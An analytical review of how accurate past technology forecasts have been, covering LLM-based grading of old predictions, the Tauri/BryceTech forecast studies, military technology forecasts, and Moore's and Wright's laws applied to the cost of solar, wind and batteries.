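Language models might reduce the human labour that makes up much of the expense of a study like Arb's. They would also apply the same instructions to every writer, which should help with the problem of graders who are fans. In January 2025 Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, tried to repeat part of the grading with a language model, using one article that Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star*. He had wanted to use Asimov's better-known *New York Times* article, but OpenAI's content filter kept rejecting it.

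Spicer first used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the predictions, but the number varied so much between runs that he switched to o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It found between 12 and 17 predictions, and a typical run produced 15, which corresponded to 10 of Arb's 14. Several of the model's predictions sometimes matched a single one of Arb's. Of the four missing predictions, Spicer suspects that the model left out two about birth rates because it classified them as unrelated to technology, and that it merged two about space with others.

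Of the ten that matched, seven got the same score from the model as from Arb. Where they differed, the model generally gave lower scores, which Luu might count in its favour. Ten is a very small sample, and Spicer had adjusted his instructions several times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model graded well. Even the 90% agreement he thought he could reach with more examples would be weak evidence. A model tuned to imitate Arb would also learn to give full marks to statements that are almost too vague to mean anything. Spicer did not try to automate the difficulty marks, or the collection of texts, which had taken five of Arb's eight weeks.

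In a follow-up, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Spicer applied Arb's scale to a newer text, researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario about the near future of AI. He found 33 predictions by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini listed 29, of which he accepted 23 as valid, and it found two that he had missed. It was much worse at grading. On the scale from 0 to 2, its marks for correctness differed from his by 0.75 on average. Based on his published marks, giving every prediction a 1 would have produced an average difference of about 0.74.

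That was a harsh test because the model couldn't search the web and its training data ended in October 2023. It also graded a prediction that it had dated to 2030, years after that cutoff.

Much larger grading efforts followed within a year. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, describes running GPT-5.1 over all 930 discussions from the December 2015 front pages of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. For each discussion, the model described what had happened since, picked the most prescient and most wrong comments, and gave the commenters letter grades. The run took about an hour and cost $58.

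At that price, researchers could grade almost anyone who has written in public. But Karpathy reports no comparison with human graders, and the letter grades aren't hit rates, since a commenter can earn an A for a perceptive remark about a product without predicting anything. There is also no separate grade for difficulty. The results are useful for finding old comments worth reading, but they are much weaker evidence about who forecasts well.

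Models do far better when the questions are precise. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a test on 1,499 questions written so that anyone could settle them later. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with different instructions, looked up each answer, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 resolved disagreements. The copies disagreed on only 131 questions. An expert forecaster carefully checked a random sample of 100 questions and found that the system had answered four incorrectly, for an estimated error rate of 4.9% (plausible range 1.6% to 9.8%).

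The models were worse at recognising bad questions. The expert thought that three of the hundred should be thrown out because they had no proper answer, and the system had caught one of them. The Gemini copies on their own would have thrown out none of the full set. This weakness hardly matters when nearly every question is sound, but in a list like Arb's, where graders often have to decide whether a sentence is a prediction at all, it could produce hundreds of confident marks for statements that nobody should have scored.

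## Large collections of specific, dated forecasts

Much of the work in grading popular books is deciding whether a sentence is a forecast. Researchers can avoid most of that work by collecting statements that already name an event and a date. With hundreds of such statements, they can also compare forecasting methods, such as asking experts or extending a trend. The Tauri Group, a consulting firm that later became Bryce Space and Technology, began doing this for the US Department of Defense in 2011. It has produced three studies using much the same procedure.

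| Study | Forecasts checked | Subjects | Horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, published by Fye and colleagues in 2013 | About 300 | Technology | Short, medium and long |
| 2012 extension | 1,055 | Technology | Short, medium and long |
| 2018, for Open Philanthropy | 435 | Technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources | Ten years or more |

For the 2012 extension, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They considered 2,092 specific enough to assess but could settle only about half of those. In 2018 the share was 57%. The forecasts analysts can settle are mostly about things somebody has measured, and nobody knows how the rest turned out.

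### What counted as a success

The analysts applied the 30% rule, under which a ten-year forecast succeeds if the event happens within three years of the predicted date. They also recorded whether each event had happened at all, even if too early or too late to count.

In 2018 Mullins also used fixed definitions to make vague language checkable. "Several" meant four to ten, "substantial" meant more than 30%, and "soon" meant within five years. The analysts treated a "likely" event as a prediction that it would happen, and discarded forecasts that something "may" happen. They counted stated probabilities of 60% or more as a yes and 40% or less as a no, and dropped anything in between. These rules make the scoring consistent, but a miss counts equally against a forecaster who said 60% and one who said 99%.

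### Trends, models, scenarios and experts

The 2011 study covered nine features of each forecast, including the type of technology, the kind of publication and the country it came from. Fye and colleagues found that only two of them, the method and the horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numbers were more accurate than those based on judgement. The 2012 extension reached the same conclusion, but this is weak confirmation because the same firm was enlarging its own collection.

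The 2018 study gives the fullest breakdown by method. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, and twelve forecasts that missed by more than 23 years.

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded under the 30% rule | Event happened at any date | Average error, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Describing a trend without calculating it | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
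| Mathematical models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

In the 2018 figures, forecasts based on measured trends were the most accurate. Their lead over scenarios and experts is larger than chance would easily produce, but chance could easily produce their lead over models and over trends described in words. The figures therefore support looking at trends of some kind, but they don't show that measuring those trends improved accuracy.

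Even the larger gaps may have little to do with method. The measured-trend forecasts came from only three documents. In a NASA report on the outlook for space, 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded, compared with 17 of 40 in a United Nations report on urban and rural population and two of ten in a report on agriculture by the UN's food agency. Success rates within this one method therefore ranged from 20% to 68%, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst methods in the table. All the forecasts in the second row came from another NASA report, and the expert forecasts came almost entirely from one 1964 study by RAND.

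Of the subjects covered, the economy had the lowest success rate, at 18%, compared with 41% for population and 37% for technology. Just over half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, which also scored poorly. Either the economy is hard to forecast or scenarios are a poor method, and Mullins says it would take a larger sample to tell which. No formula tested in the study came close to predicting a forecast's accuracy from any combination of its method, subject, horizon and origin.

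The twelve forecasts left out of the table show a different difficulty, which is that analysts can misread what a forecast meant. The largest error was 42 years, for the 1964 panel's prediction that the military would be using a lightweight rocket weapon carried by one person by 1984. The analysts dated the event to 1942, when the bazooka appeared. By their dates, five of the twelve events had already happened when the forecasts were made. The 1964 experts had probably heard of the bazooka, and the analysts themselves suspected that they were misreading forecasts like this one. They presumably also misread some forecasts in smaller ways that nobody noticed.

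### The random guess

To decide whether a method was any good, the firm compared it with a random guess. In the 2018 version, an imaginary guesser picks a horizon of *t* years, anywhere from 1 to 36. The 30% rule then gives the guesser a window of 1 + 0.6*t* years. Mullins assumed that the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, which is the longest horizon of 36 plus the largest remaining error of 23. The chance of success is therefore

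$$\text{chance} = \frac{1 + 0.6\,t}{59}$$

Averaged over all 36 horizons, this comes to 21%.

Mullins reports that every method beat the guess, but the expert forecasts succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with 21% for the guess. The mistake comes from testing whether each method was significantly worse than 21%. The experts were not, but that doesn't mean they were better. The other four methods in the table succeeded often enough above 21% that luck is a poor explanation, provided the forecasts are reasonably independent.

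Muehlhauser's doubts about the random guess, in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, also apply to the study by Fye and colleagues. The formula shows that these doubts are justified, because it depends on a 59-year span that nothing about the world determines. If the imaginary events had been spread over 40 years, the guesser would have succeeded 30% of the time, and scenarios would have looked no better than guessing. Over 100 years, the guesser would have succeeded 12% of the time, and even the experts would have beaten the guesser.

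Random guessing is also an odd baseline. Without the United Nations forecast, someone estimating the urban population in 2000 would assume that cities would keep growing as they had been, not pick a year at random. A more useful test is whether the United Nations did better than that assumption. Muehlhauser advises drawing no major conclusions from the 2018 study and treating it mainly as a collection of old forecasts that someone could grade again in a better way.

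### Whether and when

In the best-known result from these studies, Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, but expert forecasts included the most events that actually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

There is a plausible reason for this. A specialist in lasers knows what physics allows and what other laboratories are working on, and so has a good idea of which devices somebody will eventually build. But the date depends on budgets, suppliers and customers, about which the specialist may know no more than anyone else. A trend line is more useful for predicting dates. If a battery's capacity has been growing by 5% a year, a forecaster can extend the line to find the year in which it will reach any chosen level. But a forecaster can't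 use a trend line to predict the invention of a new device, because there is no past data on something that doesn't exist yet.

The 2018 results don't fit this division. The experts had the lowest share of predicted events that had happened by 2018, at a third, and the largest average error in dating those events, at ten years. The events that happened tended to arrive about six years earlier than the panel expected. So the panel was too cautious about some technologies and far too hopeful about others, including the many that had still not appeared half a century later.

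That result comes from one document, and the comparison is unfair to it. Many of the trend forecasts concern quantities that grow, such as the population of a region. A growing quantity will eventually pass almost any number, so the forecast event happens even if the predicted date was decades off. The RAND panel's questions included whether there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which were not guaranteed ever to arrive. The 2011 study may have had a milder form of the same problem, because it also compared experts and trend lines on different questions. A proper test would compare them on the same questions.

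The idea that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when is therefore reasonable but only moderately well supported. Experts in the 2011 study had the most predicted events come true, but this doesn't mean that most expert predictions come true.

Both the 2011 and the 2018 studies also found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late. This doesn't disprove the common belief that forecasters are too optimistic, because analysts can calculate an error in years only for events that have happened, which made up 56% of the 2018 sample. The other 44% includes events that forecasters expected decades ago and that still haven't happened, so the average leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts.

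### How accuracy changes with the horizon

The 2011 study found that the success rate fell steeply for longer-range forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti's report of its figures, 38% to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% did at eleven years or more. The longer-range forecasts did worse even though the 30% rule allowed them a larger error. A five-year forecast could be off by up to a year and a half, and a fifteen-year forecast by up to four and a half years.

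The 2018 study used the same rule and found no drop. The last column of this table shows the results of applying Mullins's formula for the random guess to each group separately, assuming the horizons within each group are evenly spread.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Succeeded | A random guess would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% | 31% |

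Forecasts for thirty years ahead succeeded as often as forecasts for ten, but they were judged more leniently. A thirty-year forecast counted as a success if it was right to within nine years, while a ten-year forecast had to be right to within three. The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as the guess, and the longest forecasts did only slightly better than it. The guess is a weak baseline, so the exact ratios mean little, but the wider window for longer forecasts is enough to hide a considerable loss of accuracy.

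It doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about long horizons, and neither does subject matter, because technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time in the 2018 study but only 14% in the 2011 one. The choice of documents probably matters more. Open Philanthropy picked its documents partly for their analytical rigour, whereas the 2011 collection drew more widely. The two NASA reports were also unusually successful, with 34 hits out of 65. If all 65 forecasts were about technology, the remaining technology forecasts succeeded only 13 times out of 63, or 21%, which is much closer to the 2011 result.

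Tetlock's tournaments give cleaner evidence because the questions were precise and participants gave probabilities, but they cover shorter periods. In the Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2011 to 2015, most questions closed within six months. Open Philanthropy's essay describes an analysis of how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance. Superforecasters, Tetlock's term for the small group of top performers, did much better than chance and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Their accuracy may therefore decline slowly, but the project had no questions long enough to test this.

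In an earlier project, Tetlock asked experts to forecast politics and economics up to 25 years ahead. He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people often cite this as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found the decline smaller than he had assumed. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for the longer-range questions. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting whose borders would change.

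Accuracy therefore probably falls the further ahead the forecast, but none of these studies supports a single rate of decline. The 14% is one result from one collection, which is not enough to establish a normal success rate for forecasts more than a decade ahead.

### Eighty-one forecasts about war in 2020

Kott and Perconti found far greater accuracy at even longer horizons. They studied 81 forecasts about military technology, written between 1991 and 2000 and taken from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, an Army study and a novel by a serving intelligence officer. The ten Army scientists made 637 assessments, with an average mark of 0.76 out of 1. They rarely gave partial marks, and 71 of the 81 forecasts ended up rated simply true or false.

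The marks differ a good deal by type of technology:

| Type of technology | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Sensors and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The three information categories average 0.87 and the four physical ones 0.65. If both groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, or about once in thirty if half-right statements count as wrong. Contradictory forecasts account for some of the low score at the bottom of the table. That category's nine statements include opposing predictions about whether laser weapons would be available, and likewise for electromagnetic guns, so at most seven could be entirely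 true. The information group also has a contradiction, because O'Hanlon predicted that networks would not be able to distribute imagery on the battlefield, while other authors expected live video from soldiers' helmets. Removing the contradictions would leave the gap about as wide.

The same pattern appears in other collections. Albright's judges found computing and communications the most predictable field on Kahn and Wiener's list, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots beat those about other technologies. The three studies used different forecasts, judges and rules, so their agreement makes this one of the most dependable findings in the literature. Fye and colleagues could not explain the pattern from their data, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious". Information technologies may have followed steadier trends. The marking rule may also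 contribute, since a small team can demonstrate a new sensor or piece of software in a few years, while a new tank takes decades.

Kott and Perconti published in 2018, so their judges assessed the forecasts about two years before the end of 2020. By then, a few systems they marked as absent may have appeared, and a few of O'Hanlon's statements that something would not be available may have proved wrong, though these changes would partly cancel out.

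Kott and Perconti restated their result for a NATO audience in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025). They put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on how an accurate forecast is defined, and recommended using such forecasts to plan military research. One of them has also written in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, that such forecasts are right about 70% to 80% of the time. Readers of either summary could easily miss that the 76% figure depends as much on the scoring rules as on the forecasters.

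The original paper compares the 0.76 with two other results at horizons of more than twenty years, Albright's and that of a 1981 panel on mental health care. The panel considered 18 possible developments over the next thirty years and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Unlike most of the larger studies, this one has an obvious baseline. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty, so the panel probably knew something, but 18 questions are too few to say how much.

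Kott and Perconti's review of earlier work also mentions TechCast, a long-running project that asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries. Its founder, William Halal, reported average errors of one to three years at a ten-year horizon, depending on the direction of the error. That would put many of its forecasts inside the 30% window. However, TechCast checked its own forecasts, apparently by asking experts again. Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions shows how generous such self-assessment can be.

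### How 14% and 76% can both be right

The 14% from Fye and colleagues and the 76% from Kott and Perconti measure different things. The 14% is the share of long-range forecasts whose event happened close to the predicted year. The 76% is roughly the share of predicted military systems that existed somewhere in the world by 2020, no matter how early they had arrived.

Two statements on Kott and Perconti's list show how much the scoring rule matters. The 1991 novel depicts drones scouting in 2020, but Israel had already used them that way over Lebanon in 1982. In his 2000 book, O'Hanlon expects precision-guided mortar rounds, which the Swedish army had started receiving in 1994. Both statements are true of 2020, so they count as correct under Kott and Perconti's rule, but they fail under the 30% rule because the technology came far too early. Neither forecast shows much foresight, since both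 describe things that already existed.

The 2018 study by Mullins gives a rough idea of how much timing alone can change a score. Under the 30% rule, 36% of its forecasts succeeded, compared with 56% if an event counts whenever it happened. Kott and Perconti's rule is somewhere between these, because it counts early arrivals as successes but not late ones.

Kott and Perconti also counted a technology as having arrived if it was fully tested or in experimental use, even if no army had bought it. By their account, Fye and colleagues used a stricter test, which was whether the technology had reached the predicted level of adoption. Inventions commonly take years or decades to go from a working version to wide use, so a forecaster can easily predict the invention correctly but misjudge its adoption. Kott and Perconti defend their choice by arguing that armies often delay buying a weapon until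 there is a war to fight, for political rather than technological reasons.

Kott and Perconti's handling of the wording probably lowered the forecasters' scores. They dropped statements such as "growing role of information", which could hardly have been wrong and would have counted as correct. They also removed caveats, which held authors to stronger claims than the ones they had made. Mullins's dictionary excludes most statements with caveats, and if Kott and Perconti had excluded them too, their average might have been even higher.

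Without marking both sets of forecasts under both rules, it is impossible to say how much of the remaining gap reflects skill. People who followed weapons research closely wrote the five military sources, and they may have been better informed than the average author in the 2011 collection.

Which figure is more useful depends on the decision. An army choosing which research to fund mainly needs to know whether a technology will be feasible within twenty or thirty years, and the military forecasts of the 1990s were a good guide to that. A company choosing when to build a factory needs the date, so the 14% figure is the more relevant warning.

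Neither figure counts the technologies that forecasters missed. None of the 81 statements mentions the smartphone, which soldiers now use to read maps and direct artillery. Adding a question about such omissions would be hard because there is no agreed list of what a forecaster in 1995 should have foreseen. Kott and Perconti still consider an omission just as serious as a false prediction, since an army that fails to foresee a weapon may first learn of it from an enemy.

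## Forecasting the cost of a technology from its past

The large collections of dated forecasts could not show whether extending a measured trend works better than asking experts, because the two methods were mostly used on different questions. Production costs allow a cleaner test. Researchers can check a forecast of price per watt or per tonne without a panel of judges, and they can apply the same method to many products with decades of yearly figures.

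### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. If *B* is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit at the start and *μ* is the rate of decline, the cost after *t* years is

$$y = B\,e^{-\mu t}$$

Costs fall at very different rates for different technologies. In the data used in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), they fell by about 39% a year for transistors, 11% for solar modules and less than 4% for beer.

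Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If *x* is cumulative production and *B* is now the cost of the first unit, then

$$y = B\,x^{-w}$$

Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$. Researchers call the fractional fall in cost per doubling, $1 - 2^{-w}$, the learning rate. Lafond and colleagues estimate *w* at 0.38 for solar modules, which gives a learning rate of 23%.

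If Moore's law is right, a government considering a subsidy for solar panels can wait and they will get cheaper anyway, but if Wright's law is right, somebody has to buy the expensive ones first. The data rarely show which law is right. As Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, when cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g*, doublings come at regular intervals, so a fixed fall per doubling is also a fixed fall per year, and $w = \mu/g$. For solar modules, dividing the yearly rate of cost decline ($\mu = 0.121$) by the growth rate of cumulative production ($g = 0.318$) gives $w = 0.38$, the same as the direct estimate. Causation may also run from price to production, because people buy more of a thing when its price falls.

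### Testing the laws on past data

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by using only the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used hindcasts to compare six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For every possible starting year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with the later costs.

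Wright's law forecast costs best, with Moore's law close behind. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5 at ten years and about 3 at twenty, and it differed far more between technologies than between formulas. The worst formula combined the two laws, making cost depend on both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. With so few data points per technology, the extra flexibility mostly led it to fit noise.

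They also made one real forecast, using solar data up to 2009. They expected electricity from household panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. They noted that large installations usually cost about two-thirds as much, which implies about 4 cents for large solar farms. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the actual global average for such farms at 5.7 cents, so the forecast was somewhat optimistic but within its expected error.

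Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by the average trend plus a random shock with a permanent effect. If a shortage raises the price this year, the next forecast starts from the higher price and doesn't assume a return to the old trend line. They tested the model on 53 technologies, estimating each trend from only the previous five yearly changes, and scored 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

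The errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that tend to persist in the same direction from one year to the next. When they added a parameter for this persistence and set it to 0.63 for every technology, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well. However, they chose 0.63 to produce that match, and the average of the estimates for individual technologies was only about 0.25.

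Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with Wright's law on 51 products. They used each product's actual future production, and the formula still only slightly outperformed Moore's law. A real forecaster would have to forecast production as well, and the added error could easily cancel so small an advantage.

The three studies don't amount to three independent confirmations, because they share an author, J. Doyne Farmer, and draw mostly on the same database.

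### A worked example

Suppose a product's cost has fallen by 10% a year in log terms (*μ* = 0.10). The yearly shocks have a standard deviation of *K* = 0.15, the trend comes from *m* = 20 yearly changes, and the forecast is for *τ* = 10 years ahead. The central forecast is $e^{-0.10 \times 10} = e^{-1}$, or 37% of today's cost. In Farmer and Lafond's simpler model, the standard deviation of the error in log cost is

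$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}} = 0.15\sqrt{10 + \frac{100}{20}} = 0.58$$

The first term under the root comes from ten years of accumulated shocks, and the second from not knowing the true trend exactly. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, from $e^{-1-1.14}$ to $e^{-1+1.14}$, or about 12% to 115% of today's cost. The table shows how the range changes with the assumptions.

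| Assumption | Central forecast | 95% range | Chance that the cost rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 37% | 12% to 115% | 4% |
| True trend known exactly | 37% | 15% to 93% | 2% |
| Shocks persist (0.63) | 37% | 8% to 169% | 10% |

Even if the trend is known perfectly, the top of the range is six times the bottom. The forecast is still useful to someone deciding whether to invest, since a large fall in cost is much more likely than a rise, but it is a poor guide to dates. A rough calculation with the same numbers suggests that the cost would reach 37% of today's level within three years of the date forecast for it about 40% of the time. Mullins's trend forecasts succeeded 49% of the time under a rule equally strict about dates, so they may have been about as good as forecasts of this kind can be.

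The example uses the trend and noise that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. A 10% yearly decline gives a central forecast of 30 cents for 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at 26 cents in 2020 money, or roughly 23 cents in 2013 money. The cost fell a little faster than the central forecast and ended well inside the range.

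### Trend models against experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compared trend models with expert judgement on the same questions. Meng and colleagues collected experts' past estimates for six energy technologies, generated forecasts from the same period with four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, and checked both against actual costs in 2019.

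The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, the models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. Experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030 too, which suggests the same overconfidence that Muehlhauser found in Kahn and Wiener.

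Almost all the technologies became cheaper than either the experts or the models expected. Meng and colleagues suspect that government support and market changes across the energy sector pushed costs below past trends. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes the researchers' caution that they studied one period and a set of related technologies. Because all six energy technologies benefited from the same policies, they count as closer to two or three independent cases than to six.

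Experts can greatly underestimate how fast a technology's cost will fall, as they did with wind power. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* describes a 2020 survey in which specialists expected costs in 2050 to be half of what experts had predicted five years earlier. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" for forecasting an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast. Fear of ridicule doesn't affect a forecast calculated with a formula.

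Formal models can also underestimate how quickly costs fall. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections from the large energy models that inform climate policy. On average, the models projected that the cost of solar systems would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and all the projected declines were below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Governments use these results for planning, although the modellers call them projections rather than forecasts.

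Many of those models already used Wright's law, but with added limits, such as a floor on solar costs or a cap on how fast companies could install panels. Way and colleagues found that solar costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors. When they applied Wright's law without limits to past data, most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% forecast ranges. The forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, because the cost record was short and erratic.

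Experts may still be useful where there is no trend to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than estimating costs. The researchers then look up the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but wide ranges overlap more easily than narrow ones, and the check covered only three familiar technologies.

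### Solar, wind and batteries in 2025 and 2026

Many published projections for solar and batteries were still too pessimistic in 2025, according to *Clean technology cost projections*. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the large energy models are closer to the trend than they used to be, and attribute much of the remaining gap for solar to outdated starting costs.

Baumgärtner and Farmer also split the cost of each technology into parts. Since 1990, the cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the cost of installing them hasn't fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to put up. If half of a cost is halved and the other half doesn't change, the total falls by only a quarter, and the unchanged part then makes up two-thirds of it. They therefore expect the cost of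 wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) had analyzed coal power in a similar way in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*. Coal plants got cheaper for decades, but the price of coal showed no lasting trend.

Farmer also worked on the 2022 study by Way and colleagues, who wrote that they knew of no empirical evidence for floor costs. Nearly three decades of flat installation costs do offer some evidence for the wind floor. But it is still an extrapolation, and a cheaper way of erecting turbines would let costs fall below it.

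For solar, the choice between the two laws is starting to matter. At their current growth rate, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Moore's law predicts a solar cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law with slower growth predicts $12 to $15. The next two decades may provide the data needed to tell the laws apart. Nagy and colleagues could not do so because their database had too few technologies whose production had not grown steadily.

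Wright's law also doesn't specify which units count towards cumulative production. For example, a forecaster must decide whether making electrolysers in China lowers the cost of European ones with a different design. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of electrolysers, shows that different defensible answers lead to materially different projections, even with the same learning rate.

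Batteries provided a more immediate test in December 2026, when the research firm BloombergNEF found that the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack had risen by 5% in a year. This was only the second yearly rise in the series. The price rose from $111 to $117 per kilowatt-hour, which was still 92% less than in 2010 (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026).

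A price rise in a single year is weak evidence that a trend has broken. Battery prices have fallen by an average of about 15% a year since 2010. If yearly shocks were as large as those for solar modules, the price of a product on that trend would rise in about one year out of seven. Battery prices have risen in two of sixteen years.

Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, blames the rise in battery prices on soaring demand for storage and disruptions to trade. IT之家's *BNEF：2026年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026) reports that prices rose by 16% in North America, where tariffs played a part, but fell by 4% in Europe. Some of the rise therefore reflects tariffs and shortages rather than the cost of making batteries. Most cost databases have this problem because companies keep their costs secret, so the databases often record prices instead.

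### How trends break

Processor clock speed is a well-known example of a trend that stopped. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 25 megahertz in 1989 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. At that pace, they would have reached roughly 100 gigahertz by 2014. The fastest ordinary processors ran at 4 to 5 gigahertz that year and at about 6 in the mid-2020s. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough as they shrank the transistors, so higher clock speeds would have overheated the chips.

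Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and the number of transistors kept growing. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes how the doubling time for transistor counts went from one year to two, and treats the growth as a series of waves. A forecaster in 2004 who extended the trend in the cost of a calculation would have done much better than one who extended the trend in clock speed, though both trends had looked equally solid. Forecasters could have seen signs of the clock-speed stall in the physics of heat, but not in the clock-speed figures.

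Farmer and Lafond don't model such breaks separately. They argue that the historical record already contains breaks, so the forecast errors they measured include their effects. This argument is fair for breaks as large and as common as those in their data, so it depends on how the technologies got into the data.

In "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?", Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, American corn and nuclear power. The cost of nuclear electricity had generally doubled or tripled, while American forecasts of it stayed too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Investors would have learned of the rising cost sooner by extending the trend than by relying on experts, so nuclear power isn't a failure of the method. But dropping it makes the tested technologies more alike than technologies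 in general.

A subtler problem is that Farmer and Lafond chose which technologies to keep by looking at improvement over each one's whole record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict. A product whose price fell for ten years and then rose for ten would probably have been dropped, along with the bad forecasts it would have produced. They reran the test on random halves of the remaining technologies and got similar results, but those samples still left out the technologies they had dropped.

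The database was already selective before that. Its compilers took most of the figures from published studies of cost curves, and researchers tend to study products whose costs have fallen. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a representative sample. Way and colleagues go further, saying that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. For example, capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

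Based on the hindcasts, a technology whose costs have fallen for a long time will probably keep getting cheaper at a similar rate, and forecasters can estimate the error. The hindcasts give no reason to expect a new technology's costs to fall in the same way. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) builds learning rates into cost estimates for the magnets and lasers of fusion power plants. No commercial fusion plant exists, so any learning rate for one has to come from other products.

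### From cheaper to used

A cost forecast also doesn't predict what people will do with a technology once it is cheap. Many of Kurzweil's predictions about daily life got this wrong, and it is hard to predict even for a product as simple as a solar panel. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* describes the spread of solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars as particularly hard to project because it depends on non-technical conditions that differ between countries. Quartz reported in 2021 that solar and wind costs had beaten expert forecasts, but that politics and established energy companies had slowed adoption, which lagged behind. Large energy models, in contrast, have underestimated adoption. Baumgärtner and Farmer found several scenarios with less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has.

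Way and colleagues wrote three scenarios for how quickly the world replaces fossil fuels and calculated the cost of each, instead of forecasting adoption. They estimated about an 80% chance that a fast transition would be cheaper than no transition, but did not estimate how likely governments and companies are to choose a fast one.

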